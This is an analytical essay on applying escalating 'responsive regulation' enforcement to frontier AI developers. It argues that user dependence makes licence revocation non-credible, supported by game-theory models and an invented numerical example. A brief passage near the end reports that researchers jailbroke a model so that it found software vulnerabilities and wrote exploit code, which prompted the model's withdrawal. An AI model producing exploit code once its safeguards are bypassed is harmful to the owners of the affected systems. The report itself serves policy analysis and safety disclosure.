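# Designing escalating enforcement for frontier AI developers as their products become indispensable

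## How the enforcement pyramid works and why dependence threatens it

Responsive regulation is a theory of how governments should enforce rules against businesses. The regulator starts with persuasion, turns to harsher measures if the firm keeps breaking the rules, and eases off when the firm complies. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), the book that gave the theory its name, presents the regulator's options as an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base and loss of the firm's licence at the tip. Australian regulators in fields from nursing homes to environmental protection have drawn their own pyramids.

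The scheme seems well suited to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A licence would allow a developer to train models above some capability threshold and supply them to customers, on conditions a regulator could check. Revoking the licence would make further supply illegal.

Suppose a regulator discovers that a developer has committed a serious breach by hiding the results of safety tests that one of its models failed. Hospitals already use the model to sort incoming patients by urgency, and banks use it to screen payments for fraud. The regulator can send a stern letter or levy a fine that the company will barely notice. Its only strong power is to revoke the licence, which would immediately take the model away from the hospitals and banks too. Dependence here means how much users would lose, and for how long, if the service stopped.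 It now protects the developer, although nobody planned this and the statute has not changed.

### Two routes to tit-for-tat

Officials and academics have long disagreed about why companies obey the law. Ayres and Braithwaite found that most scholars of regulation favored tough sanctions, while most working regulators favored persuasion. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, the American political scientist John Scholz (1984) approached the dispute by treating the dealings between a firm and an agency as a repeated game and asking when each does better by cooperating.

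Scholz took his example from two air pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on changes to the production process that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule for years and delayed its own modernisation. It eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as ineffectively as it could. Scholz put rough yearly figures on both outcomes and added hypothetical ones for the two remaining combinations.

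| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons of pollution avoided; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons avoided; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons avoided; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons avoided; firm pays $3 million |

Evading saves the firm $1 million whether or not the agency is strict, and being strict gains the agency 25 tons whether or not the firm evades. In a single encounter, both therefore choose the hostile option and end up in the bottom right-hand corner, where the air is dirtier and the firm poorer than if both had cooperated. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

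The best strategy can change when the game is repeated. Robert Axelrod, another political scientist, had run computer tournaments in which game theorists entered strategies for playing a prisoner's dilemma over some 200 rounds. One of the simplest entries, tit-for-tat, did consistently well. It cooperated in the first round and then copied whatever the other player had done in the previous round. In tit-for-tat enforcement, a regulator cooperates with a firm until it breaks the rules, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies. A firm that always cheats can fool the agency only once, while one that reforms benefits almost immediately. The rule is also simple enough for any firm to predict how the agency will respond.

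The result holds only if the firm cares enough about future rounds, a condition that Scholz states exactly. It also assumes that punishment affects only the agency, which counts pollution avoided, and the firm, which counts its own money. The table leaves out the firm's customers, who in California did not lose a service they needed when an agency insisted on a scrubber.

Scholz assumes that firms care only about cost. This did not match what Braithwaite had seen when he interviewed executives and followed inspectors in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Nursing home managers had agreed to expensive changes, saying that the law required them, even where the authorities never prosecuted anybody. Braithwaite argued in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990) that the same executive can be a profit-seeker at one moment and a law-abiding citizen at another. Regulators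 who only persuade will therefore fail when executives are seeking profit, but those who mostly punish will insult executives who are willing to comply, spend heavily on litigation, and teach the whole industry to look for loopholes. He added that regulators must rely more on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI.

From these premises Braithwaite also arrived at tit-for-tat. He and Scholz agreed on forgiveness, but for different reasons. Scholz wanted cooperation to stay profitable, and Braithwaite wanted the firm to become the kind of firm that complies. Both cite Chester Bowles, who drew on his time at the American wartime price-control office to estimate that about 20 per cent of firms will obey any rule and about 5 per cent will try to evade it. The other 75 per cent will probably obey too, but only if they believe the government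 can punish the 5 per cent. Those percentages mean little in an industry with a handful of frontier developers, but the belief that the government can punish evaders still matters there, perhaps more, because every developer will be watching what happens to the first one caught.

The two accounts start from very different places, so their agreement supports the theory. But both assume that the regulator can in fact punish a firm that cheats, and their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

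### The steps, from persuasion to revocation

With a single punishment, a regulator can play tit-for-tat only crudely. Braithwaite's answer, which he first proposed in a 1985 book on coal mine safety, was to divide the punishment into steps. In the version that he described in 1990, and that he and Ayres repeated two years later, the regulator moves up one step each time the last one fails:

1. Persuasion: an official explains what is wrong and tries to coax the firm into fixing it.
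2. A warning letter.
3. A civil penalty, meaning a fine without a criminal charge.
4. Criminal prosecution.
5. Closure of the plant, or temporary suspension of the licence.
6. Permanent revocation of the licence.

In the drawing, the area of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, so most enforcement happens at the bottom. For an AI developer, step five might mean withdrawing a model for a few weeks, and step six would end the licensed business. Ayres and Braithwaite defend the pyramid's shape but offer the particular steps only as an example, since they expected different industries to need different ones. Braithwaite later summarised the approach as a presumption in favour of the lower steps until they fail, together with a clear signal that the regulator can go higher.

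Fines and prosecutions penalize a firm, so they work on firms that weigh penalties against gains. Suspension and revocation are incapacitating sanctions, which stop a firm from doing harm whether or not it makes that calculation. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator needed both kinds. Some inspectors had told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who so resented taking instructions that they let the government put them out of business rather than comply. Other firms may calculate that the offence is worth more than any fine. A developer racing its rivals to a very large market could easily be in that position, so a regulator would find it hard to do without suspension and revocation at the top of the pyramid.

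The middle of the pyramid also matters because it lets the regulator fit punishments to offences. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of rising seriousness and a law with only two punishments, which suit the third and fourth. The two mildest offences go unpunished because the public would find either punishment excessive. The worst offence gets a punishment that everybody finds too light, and a bold enough firm may find the offence profitable. Extra sanctions fill these gaps and discourage stalling. A firm that expects to bargain with the regulator gains by holding out, because delay postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. It loses that advantage if each month of delay brings a heavier penalty.

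A second pyramid applies to whole industries. At its base, the state leaves firms to regulate themselves. At the next level, firms write their own rules, which the state ratifies and can enforce. At the third level, the government writes the rules and officials may punish violations. At the top, the government also writes the rules, but officials must punish violations. One developer's misconduct could push all its competitors up this pyramid, so they have some reason to restrain that developer.

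### Benign big guns

The claim that severe powers allow gentle enforcement grew out of a survey. For *Of Manners Gentle*, Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) interviewed senior officials at 96 Australian regulatory agencies, scored each agency on 39 features of its policy and practice, and used a clustering program to group similar agencies, which produced seven groups. They called one group of 17 the benign big guns because its core agencies held enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over a commercial bank, the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke a station's licence, and the oil and gas regulators of two states could shut down rigs, but they all preferred to talk. When asked what would happen if a bank wilfully defied the Reserve Bank, its officials replied that this was inconceivable.

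The finding is weaker than it sounds. One of the 39 features was whether an agency held huge powers over companies' finances that it threatened to use but never did, so the researchers had partly built the group into their measurements. The 17 also include the patents office and a food inspectorate, which Grabosky and Braithwaite admit makes little theoretical sense. Still, the pattern is probably real, because when they ran a different analysis on 105 features, many of them about legal powers, the benign big guns stood out more clearly than any other type.

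Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show how well any of the 96 agencies achieved its goals. The data show only that Australian agencies with greater powers tended to enforce more gently in the mid-1980s, so they do not establish whether the pyramid works. Some of the case material is also discouraging. In 1983, after complaints, the Broadcasting Tribunal monitored 19 commercial radio stations and found that eight were playing less than the required 20 per cent of Australian music. It warned the worst offender, but a month later the station was still in breach and evidently not worried about its licence.

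Ayres and Braithwaite nevertheless drew a conjecture from the group. Cooperative regulation should succeed, they propose, where three things hold:

- the regulator plays tit-for-tat;
- it has a range of sanctions to climb through;
- its top sanction, the most severe response it legally has, is very severe.

The last of these is the least obvious. They expect that adding more severe penalties at the top of the pyramid will lead to more cases being settled at the bottom, because firms will settle early to avoid those penalties. Braithwaite had proposed this tentatively and asked for fieldwork to test it. The results are still disputed. On his website, Braithwaite lists later studies as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, while *Responsive regulation (2)*, published by Regulatory Frontlines in 2020, still judged its general success to be unclear. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*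 (Gezelius, 2019) argues that the outcome depends on the institutions around the regulator, because different institutions give people different moral reasons to comply.

### Keeping the threat in the background

A regulator's severe powers are supposed to secure compliance without anyone mentioning them. This follows from what Ayres and Braithwaite call the minimal sufficiency principle, which holds that people are more likely to adopt a rule as their own when the pressure that secures their compliance is less forceful and conspicuous. Regulators need firms to adopt rules in this way because they cannot monitor every firm every day. The support comes from psychology experiments, largely on children and college students, in which conspicuous rewards and punishments weakened people's own motivation once the experimenters removed them. These experiments are weak evidence about corporations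 but better evidence about the engineers and compliance staff inside them, who may well work harder for a regulator that treats them as professionals.

An unspoken threat works only on people who believe in it, so the regulator needs what Ayres and Braithwaite call an image of invincibility. They take the idea from Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors in the early 1980s. The courts imposed trivial fines, so the inspectors bluffed. They dwelt on the shame of a court appearance and let polluters think that an unpleasant end was inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite infer that a regulator's reputation may matter more than its actual powers, though they doubt that such a fragile image would last long among more litigious businesses, such as those in the United States. As an example of how to damage that image, they cite the chairman of the Broadcasting Tribunal, who complained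 publicly in 1987 that gaps in the law had left the tribunal a "toothless tiger". Newspapers put the phrase in their headlines.

Bluffing seems unlikely to work against a frontier AI developer. Unlike the polluters, who did not know what a court would do to them, a developer can work out how many hospitals would object to a revocation. It knows who its customers are and how heavily they use its models, probably better than the regulator does.

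### Where the founders saw the trouble

Braithwaite noticed early on that a power can be too severe to be useful. Many agencies, he wrote, have no effective power except to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that politicians and the public will accept it only for the most extraordinary offences. Firms therefore have little reason to believe that such an agency will punish them if they don't cooperate.

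The Broadcasting Tribunal, which began work in 1977, had almost no sanctions between minor inconveniences and destroying a broadcaster's business. It could not take a station off the air even for a day without full revocation hearings. By the time Grabosky and Braithwaite studied it, it had never revoked or suspended a licence for a breach of its standards. It had renewed five radio licences for one year instead of three and attached special conditions to a few others.

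Ayres and Braithwaite warned that an agency that seldom uses its most severe powers risks a legal defeat or a forced political retreat the first time it tries. Such a retreat would do harm well beyond that one case, because every firm that had behaved well out of caution would learn that the caution was unnecessary. Ayres and Braithwaite also observed that firms are unlikely to take much notice of a maximum penalty that an agency could not politically carry out.

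This second remark makes a distinction that is missing from their conjecture about tall pyramids, between the top sanction in the statute and the highest usable sanction. The highest usable sanction is the most severe response the regulator would in fact use, given the harm to the public. If that is what firms respond to, a legislature that adds a harsher power to the statute may not make the pyramid any taller in practice.

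Ayres and Braithwaite also said that their example pyramid might suit workplace safety, the environment or nursing homes but not banking. They gave no reason, beyond noting that different fields call for different sanctions. Grabosky and Braithwaite describe an episode that suggests one. In 1979 the Bank of Adelaide was failing because of a subsidiary's bad property investments. The Governor of the Reserve Bank quietly told its chairman to arrange a merger within two days, or the Reserve Bank would take control. The chairman arranged one. The threat was credible because the Reserve Bank had legal power to seize a bank and keep it running, so the depositors would still have had a bank. If the regulator could only have closed the bank, it would have been threatening the depositors as well as the chairman. A healthy and very rich AI company would resist more than a bank that was already failing.

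The television station and the indispensable AI model both leave a regulator unwilling to act, but for different reasons. Taking a station off the air is out of proportion to most breaches. That objection weakens as the breach gets worse, and a designer can deal with lesser breaches by adding lesser penalties. With the AI model, the obstacle is disruption cost, the loss that a sanction imposes on users and the public as distinct from the firm. This loss grows with every hospital that signs up, even in years when the developer does nothing wrong, and a worse breach does not reduce it. It applies to the suspension on step five as well as the revocation on step six. A regulator could therefore have the full range of sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, play tit-for-tat faithfully, and still be unable to use the upper steps against a serious breach, if doing so would hurt the public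 more than the breach does.

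## Testing whether a threat of revocation is believable

A designer can check in advance whether a regulator would be willing to use each of its sanctions. The check starts from the repeated game that Scholz used and requires rough estimates of how much the sanction would harm the public and how much the developer would gain from the breach.

### The repeated game and its hidden assumption

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats while the other cooperates gets T, the temptation payoff. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both cheat, each gets P, the punishment. A player who cooperates while the other cheats gets S, the sucker's payoff. T is the largest, followed by R, P and S.

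Axelrod wrote the weight that players give to the next round, compared with the present one, as w, a number between 0 and 1. It is lower for players who are impatient or who doubt that there will be a next round. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, only two ways of cheating need checking. A player can cheat every time, which yields T once and P ever after, or alternate between cheating and cooperating, which yields T and S by turns. Neither beats steady cooperation if w is at least as large as both of these fractions:

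- (T − R) / (T − P), which rules out cheating every time;
- (T − R) / (R − S), which rules out alternating.

With Axelrod's usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so cooperation holds if the next round counts at least two-thirds as much as this one. For the firm in Scholz's air pollution table, both fractions are 1/2.

A frontier developer may not meet even that condition. If its executives think the next model will settle the race with their competitors, they will care little about penalties in later rounds and might cheat even against a regulator that always retaliated.

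Treating enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the regulator always does better by punishing a firm that evades (P) than by letting it evade (S). For Scholz's agency, the difference was 25 tons of pollution. If strictness also interrupted a service, and the public minded the interruption as much as 30 tons of pollution, the agency would do better to let the firm evade. A firm that could work this out would evade in every round.

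Ayres and Braithwaite found the same reversal when they modelled capture, in which lobbying or bribery leads a regulator to care about the firm's profits. Once a captured regulator prefers tolerating a breach to punishing it, it stops retaliating. Dependence can have the same effect on an honest regulator who is concerned about patients. Ayres and Braithwaite would counter capture by giving a public interest group a seat at the negotiations and the right to prosecute, so that it could act if the regulator did not. That remedy is less useful here because a patients' group may be the least likely to demand that hospitals lose a system they rely on.

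### A test for each sanction

If punishing is sometimes too expensive for the regulator, the designer has to ask about each sanction separately. The regulator will use a sanction if

harm averted + deterrence gained elsewhere > disruption cost + legal and political cost.

Harm averted means the further damage the breach would cause if the regulator took no action. Deterrence gained elsewhere is the value of this sanction in preventing later breaches, mostly by other developers. The legal and political cost includes litigation, the risk of losing it, and the trouble that ministers and customers can make for the regulator.

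The threat of the sanction will deter a developer if

loss from the sanction × probability that the regulator uses it > gain from the breach.

The probability covers the regulator discovering the breach, proving it, and then deciding to act. The developer can estimate how likely that decision is by doing the regulator's calculation itself, which links the two conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite also pictured firms weighing each sanction by the chance that the agency could impose it. They expected this calculation to be expensive even for a large company with the best lawyers. That would leave the agency some room to bluff, though probably not much against a developer that knows its own customers.

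Officials may give the harms of revocation more weight than its benefits, because journalists can interview the victims of a resulting hospital outage the same day, while nobody can identify the people whom the revocation saved. Regulators are therefore likely to revoke somewhat less often than the first condition implies.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, in billions of dollars. A developer hides the results of failed safety tests and gains 2 by bringing its model to market sooner. Revoking its licence would cost the developer 100, roughly the value of the business. Revocation would avert 5 in further harm and bring a benefit of 1 by preventing breaches elsewhere. Its legal and political cost would be 1, and the public would lose 0.2 for each day that users lacked a replacement.

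Whether the regulator will revoke now depends on the switching time, which is how long users need to move their work to another model or go back to working without one. If they need 90 days, disruption costs 18 and revocation costs 19 in total, so the regulator will not use it for a benefit of 6. If they need only 10 days, disruption costs 2 and revocation costs 3 in total, so the regulator will use it. The break-even point is 25 days.

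The regulator could instead freeze the developer's growth by forbidding it to release new models or take on new customers. A freeze is a partial stop, an order that halts only part of the business. Existing users keep their service, so the public loses only 1 in total. The benefit is 3, and the developer loses 15.

| | Revocation, 90 days to switch | Revocation, 10 days to switch | Freeze on growth |
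|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the public | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Cost to the public | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Will the regulator use it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss to the developer | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| Probability needed to deter a breach worth 2 | above 2% | above 2% | above 13% |

With a switching time of 90 days, the freeze is the most severe sanction the regulator can use, even though revocation is at the top of the pyramid. The freeze is enough to deter this breach if the developer thinks it has more than about a 13 per cent chance of being caught and frozen.

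The threat of a freeze would not deter a breach worth 20 to the developer. Even a certain freeze would leave the developer 5 better off, and the regulator would still be unwilling to revoke the licence. The same problem applies to any breach worth between 15 and 100 to the developer, unless the breach is so harmful that revocation becomes worthwhile. On these figures, the harm averted would have to exceed 18, more than three times the harm in the example. The regulator could therefore still revoke a licence to prevent a catastrophe, but the developer would be safe from revocation for a wide range of serious breaches that are less harmful.

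The break-even switching time is the harm averted plus the deterrence gained elsewhere, minus the legal and political cost, all divided by the daily disruption cost. In the example this is (5 + 1 − 1) / 0.2, or 25 days. This assumes that the daily loss stays constant until users have switched. If users moved over gradually and the daily loss shrank steadily to zero, total disruption would halve and the break-even time would rise to 50 days. The first days might also be much worse than the rest, for instance in a hospital with no staff trained to work without the model. A regulator would have to measure all this for different groups of users.

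If twice as many people come to rely on the model and the daily cost rises to 0.4, the break-even point falls to 12.5 days. Revoking a licence may be worthwhile when the licence is granted but not two years later, so the regulator would have to repeat the calculation as the market grows.

The same growth gives the developer more to lose. With twice as many customers, it might lose 200 from revocation, and the probability of revocation needed to deter a breach worth 2 would fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Dependence therefore makes revocation both less likely and more damaging to the developer. The threat may still work if the developer sees even a small chance of revocation, but if it is certain that the regulator will never revoke, its expected loss is zero however much it stands to lose.

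The 2 per cent figure is a little misleading because it includes the chance of detection. A developer that expects to be caught one time in five would have to believe that the regulator would revoke in more than 10 per cent of the cases it discovered. That is a lot to believe of a regulator that loses three times as much as it gains by revoking.

### The limits of a larger fine

A very large fine would take money from the developer and leave the service running, but it may not fill the gap between the freeze and revocation. The American law professor John Coffee explained why in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). He began from the economists' rule that a penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of conviction exceeds the gain. As the chance of conviction falls, the fine has to rise, and eventually it exceeds everything the company has, a problem Coffee called the deterrence trap.

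Coffee gives the example of a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of getting caught is 8 per cent, only a fine above $12.5 million would deter it. The company cannot pay that, and it has no more reason to fear a $12.5 million fine than any other fine that would ruin it. An individual who could not pay would still fear prison, but a company cannot go to prison. Shareholders will not make up the difference either, because, as Coffee points out in *Crime and the Corporation*, limited liability caps what the law can take from them.

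The trap matters most for offences that are easy to hide. Coffee argued that economists had underrated the trap because they mostly studied price-fixing, which involves many companies and tends to be discovered. A safety violation inside a single firm has fewer witnesses. The people involved can also tell themselves they are making a judgement call, which makes intent harder to prove. A developer's concealment of failed safety tests fits this description closely.

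Coffee's rule implies that a developer today is in the trap if its chance of being caught and fined is smaller than the gain from the breach divided by what it can pay. For a breach worth $2 billion, fines fail to deter a developer able to pay $100 billion only if its chance of punishment is below 2 per cent. If it can pay only $10 billion, fines fail at any chance below 20 per cent.

Developers differ widely on this measure. A developer owned by a large, profitable technology company can pay from the parent's other businesses if the law makes the parent liable, so the trap seems unlikely to apply except to breaches that are very well hidden. An independent developer funded by investors may have an enormous valuation but little cash. It would have to borrow or sell shares to pay, just when the fine had made both harder. Coffee doubted that banks would lend much to a newly convicted company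 for this purpose, particularly with civil lawsuits on the way.

Breaches that promise a larger gain are also harder to deter. If concealing a test result could give a developer a lead worth half the company's value, no fine would deter it unless the chance of punishment were above 50 per cent. The trap is therefore most likely to arise with breaches committed to win a race.

The largest fine a regulator can credibly threaten against a developer with no substitute may be well below what the developer could pay. A fine that pushed it into insolvency could interrupt the service just as revocation would, so regulators need to test whether that threat is believable, as with any other sanction. Coffee similarly expected judges to hold back from severe fines because the harm passes through the company to people who did nothing wrong. American prosecutors already settle with many large companies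 without a conviction, partly for fear of destroying them.

### Deterrence from a small doubt

If fines and freezes leave a gap, the regulator may have to rely on developers' uncertainty about whether it would revoke. Economists have studied a similar problem with chain stores. A chain has shops in several towns and faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. If a competitor enters, the chain can either start a price war, which hurts both of them, or share the market. It would like a reputation for starting price wars, because then nobody would enter.

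The German economist Reinhard Selten showed that this reputation should be impossible if everybody knows the chain's true costs. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. The competitor in the second-last town can see that a price war there would therefore deter nobody, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Developers could reason this way about a regulator that everybody knows is unwilling to bear the disruption.

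*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes one assumption, so that competitors now think there is a slight chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight entrants too, because the first time it shares a market, every competitor will know that it is ordinary and will enter. In one version of the model, competitors who put the chance at one in a thousand stay out as long as more than ten towns remain, so the chain hardly ever has to fight.

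If the regulator takes the place of the chain and developers take the place of its competitors, the 2 per cent in the invented example seems plausible. A developer that doesn't think the regulator reckless need only suspect that a new minister might worry less about disruption, or that officials might underestimate it. Kreps and Wilson add that the reputation can survive even if every competitor privately knows that the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) worked out arguments of this kind in detail.

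The invented figures make the comparison less reassuring. With a switching time of 90 days, revocation costs 19 and averts 5 of harm, so the regulator is 14 worse off before counting deterrence. The example valued deterrence elsewhere at only 1. To be worthwhile as an investment in reputation, revocation would have to prevent at least three more breaches of the same size, since preventing two would avert only 10 of harm. A chain with hundreds of shops has enough later encounters to justify an early price war, but a regulator supervising a handful of frontier developers may not expect three more breaches this serious. Without that expectation, it has no reason to imitate a tougher regulator.

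The regulator must also care enough about the future. Kreps and Wilson find that a chain store that discounts later towns too heavily gives in at the first challenge. On the invented figures, the regulator would have to weight the next confrontation at least 74 per cent as heavily as the present one. Confrontations this serious might come years apart, and the official who bears the blame for disrupting hospitals will often have left before the benefit arrives.

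It is also hard for a regulator to build a reputation for toughness by imposing a freeze. On these figures, a freeze is worthwhile even for a regulator that would never revoke, so developers learn little from it about whether this one would. A regulator can show that it is tough only by imposing a sanction that a more timid regulator would have avoided. The freeze is still valuable for its direct effects.

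Losing a reputation is much easier. In the model, a single failure to fight proves that the chain is ordinary, whether or not it had made a threat. Real developers would infer less from inaction if the breach was minor or the facts unclear, since a tough regulator might also have let it go. If the breach is serious and public, they will probably conclude that the regulator isn't tough. Kreps and Wilson also assume that everyone sees how each earlier encounter ended. Regulators often settle in private, which hides the times they back down but also the times they hold firm.

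Developers may also have reputations to defend. In one version of Kreps and Wilson's model, the chain store is also unsure whether its competitor is the kind that will enter the market no matter what. Each side then keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up, even if both are almost certainly losing money. They compare this to the game of chicken. In a fight over a suspended AI model, users would suffer much of the harm while the developer and regulator each waited for the other to give in.

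A regulator can make such a standoff less likely by rewarding the developer for helping. Ayres and Braithwaite take this idea from Dilip Abreu, an economist who studied how cartels discipline their members. The punishment starts with a short, painful phase, followed by a longer, easier one that the firm reaches sooner if it cooperates. A suspended developer might be allowed to return earlier if it helps its customers move their data and set up a replacement. This help would reduce the disruption and so make the suspension easier to use. The approach depends on the regulator having a worse sanction that it would really use if the developer refuses, such as a longer freeze on growth.

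These mathematical models of chain stores and cartels show that a small doubt can be enough to deter. Whether developers have that doubt depends on the particular regulator and government. A designer who doesn't know whether they have it would be unwise to count on the 2 per cent.

### The commitment problem

Governments sometimes try to remove the doubt by promising to act, but a promise can be sensible to make and foolish to keep later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are standing.

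Bank bailouts follow the same pattern. Before a crisis, a government wants banks to believe it will let them fail. During the crisis, it finds that a rescue costs less than a collapse of the payment system. Bankers who foresee the rescue take larger risks and have some reason to make their banks bigger and harder to close.

A developer could respond to a threat of revocation in the same way, because it partly controls how long its customers take to leave. It can store their data in a format that competitors' products can't read, or build its model so deeply into their work that replacing it means retraining their staff. In the invented example, raising the switching time from 20 days to 40 raises the cost of revocation from 5 to 9, against a benefit of 6. The threat would then no longer be believable, even though the developer had broken no rule. Many companies do such things to keep their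 customers, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a developer had done them to escape punishment.

A legislature could try to make the threat binding by requiring the regulator to revoke the licence after certain breaches. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it to show the enemy that it cannot retreat. But legislators can still suspend the requirement. If a mandatory revocation were about to take a model away from thousands of hospitals, a government could pass an emergency exemption within days, and developers would know this. The rule would still have some effect, because ministers would have to defend a public and embarrassing exemption. That would make it politically harder to let a developer off, but revocation would be just as disruptive as before.

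Shortening the time users need to switch reduces the disruption revocation causes. If users could leave within 10 days, the harm to the public would be 3 and the benefit 6, so the regulator would want to carry out the revocation when the time came. It would not need a reputation for toughness or a law compelling it to act, and a developer that compared the same figures would conclude that the threat was real.

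## Measuring dependence on a developer, and what the 2026 cut-offs showed

To work out the break-even switching time, a regulator needs to know how much users lose each day without a service and how many days they need to replace it. Both numbers depend on what the regulator takes away. Users who lose one model can often switch to another from the same company. If they lose access to all of the company's models, they have to go to a competitor. If the competitors have no spare capacity, or have built their products on the same model, users have to work without AI.

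The US government twice cut off users of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2026. These episodes give a rough idea of how large the numbers can be.

### Dependence on a model, a developer and AI in general

| | Losing one model | Losing one developer | Losing AI altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | The developer's other models | Competitors' models | Staff and older software |
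| What takes time | Retesting the work on another model | Signing contracts, moving data, rebuilding and retesting | Hiring and retraining people |
| What may run short | The developer's own computing power | Competitors' computing power | Trained staff |
| Hidden links | Products that run on the model under another name | Suppliers that resell the developer's models | A cloud company or chip maker that several developers share |

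The number of customers is a poor guide to dependence on a developer. A regulator should start with the critical users, meaning those whose loss of the service would endanger people or interrupt payments, power or government work. It can then estimate the daily loss and switching time for each group separately. In the invented example, users lost $0.2 billion a day for 90 days, or $18 billion in all. Suppose hospitals and banks lose $0.05 billion of that a day and need 180 days to switch. Firms that have built the model deep into their software lose another $0.05 billion a day for 150 days, and all other users lose $0.1 billion a day for 15 days. The total is still $18 billion, but the other users account for half of the initial daily loss and only a twelfth of the total, so a regulator that looked only at the first day would give them too much weight.

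The regulator also needs to know how much of each critical user's work would stop for lack of a fallback. A user with several suppliers may still have no fallback for some of its work. DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses AI to review its programmers' code. In July 2026 its co-founder wrote that the system sends easier work to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. Kimi is a fallback for Fable only if it can do the harder work. DoorDash previously used two other Anthropic models for code review, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and could presumably return to them if it lost access to Fable alone, but not if it lost access to all of Anthropic's models.

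DoorDash also supplied one of the few published estimates of switching time. It told investigators for two committees of the US House of Representatives that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could move most of its other uses almost immediately, so an average across all 25 families would understate its dependence on that one model.

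Estimates like this depend on who is asking. DoorDash was answering legislators who disliked its use of Chinese models, so it had a reason to suggest it could stop using them. Customers of a developer facing revocation would have a reason to sound dependent, particularly if they liked the product. Instead of relying on their word, a regulator could have critical users work without the model for a day, much as hospitals test their backup generators. Outages would provide similar information without a planned test if users had to record what stopped and for how long.

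Competitors can take on new customers only if they have the chips to serve them. Suppose one developer serves 40 per cent of demand at the busiest hour, and its competitors serve the other 60 per cent but could serve at most 75. They could absorb 15 of the developer's 40 points, and the other 25 would go unserved until somebody installed more chips. But if critical users make up only 10 of the 40, competitors could serve all of them on the first day, provided those users were put ahead of other new customers. The regulator therefore needs figures for the busiest hour, with critical users counted separately.

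It also needs to know which suppliers would fail together. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. A customer that used Composer 2 and kept Moonshot's Kimi in reserve might have thought it had two unrelated suppliers. Many models can share one base. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that developers have derived over 100,000 models from Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

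Qwen is open-weight, so anybody can download the model and run it on their own machines. Downloaded copies would keep working if Alibaba were sanctioned, though versions built on Qwen may have inherited any flaw in the original model. Customers reach a closed model such as Claude over the internet, so withdrawing it stops every product that runs on it the same day. Dependence therefore protects the developer of a closed model from revocation much more than it protects the developer of an open one, whose users can keep running the model without the developer.

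### Designating systemically important developers

Collecting all these measurements for every AI company would be expensive, so a regulator has to choose where to start. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a category of Systemically Important AI Institutions, borrowing from the international rules for the largest banks. It would cover developers whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the wider AI ecosystem because of their capabilities, their share of computing power or how far other systems rely on them. These developers would face stricter safety requirements in proportion to the company's overall footprint, regardless of the risk of any single model.

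Mehta's scheme covers the systems that developers use internally, so a regulator would have to change it before using it to measure customers' dependence. It estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying the computing power used to train it, its autonomy, and its reach into other systems. A regulator deciding whether to revoke a licence also needs to know how much harm would result if the model stopped running. The two harms will often rise together, but if a limited, well-behaved model schedules operations in most of a country's hospitals, stopping it would cause far more harm than letting it run.

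Mehta also scores reach relative to the most widely deployed model. If every developer doubled its customers, no score would change, although the daily harm from revoking any of their licences might double. Dependence should be measured in absolute units, such as the number of hospitals that rely on a developer and the days they would need to switch. Mehta's suggestion of recalculating a model's score whenever its reach changes would also suit a measure of dependence, since a developer can become indispensable between annual reviews.

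Designation could also weaken the threat of revocation by making public which developers the government would find hardest to close, so it would have to come with duties that make those developers easier to replace. The rules may not last, either. Mehta points out that American officials tightened their framework for designating financial firms in 2023 and in 2026 proposed to reverse part of that change.

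### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June 2026, but three days later nobody could use either. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. Officials had also asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic's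 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

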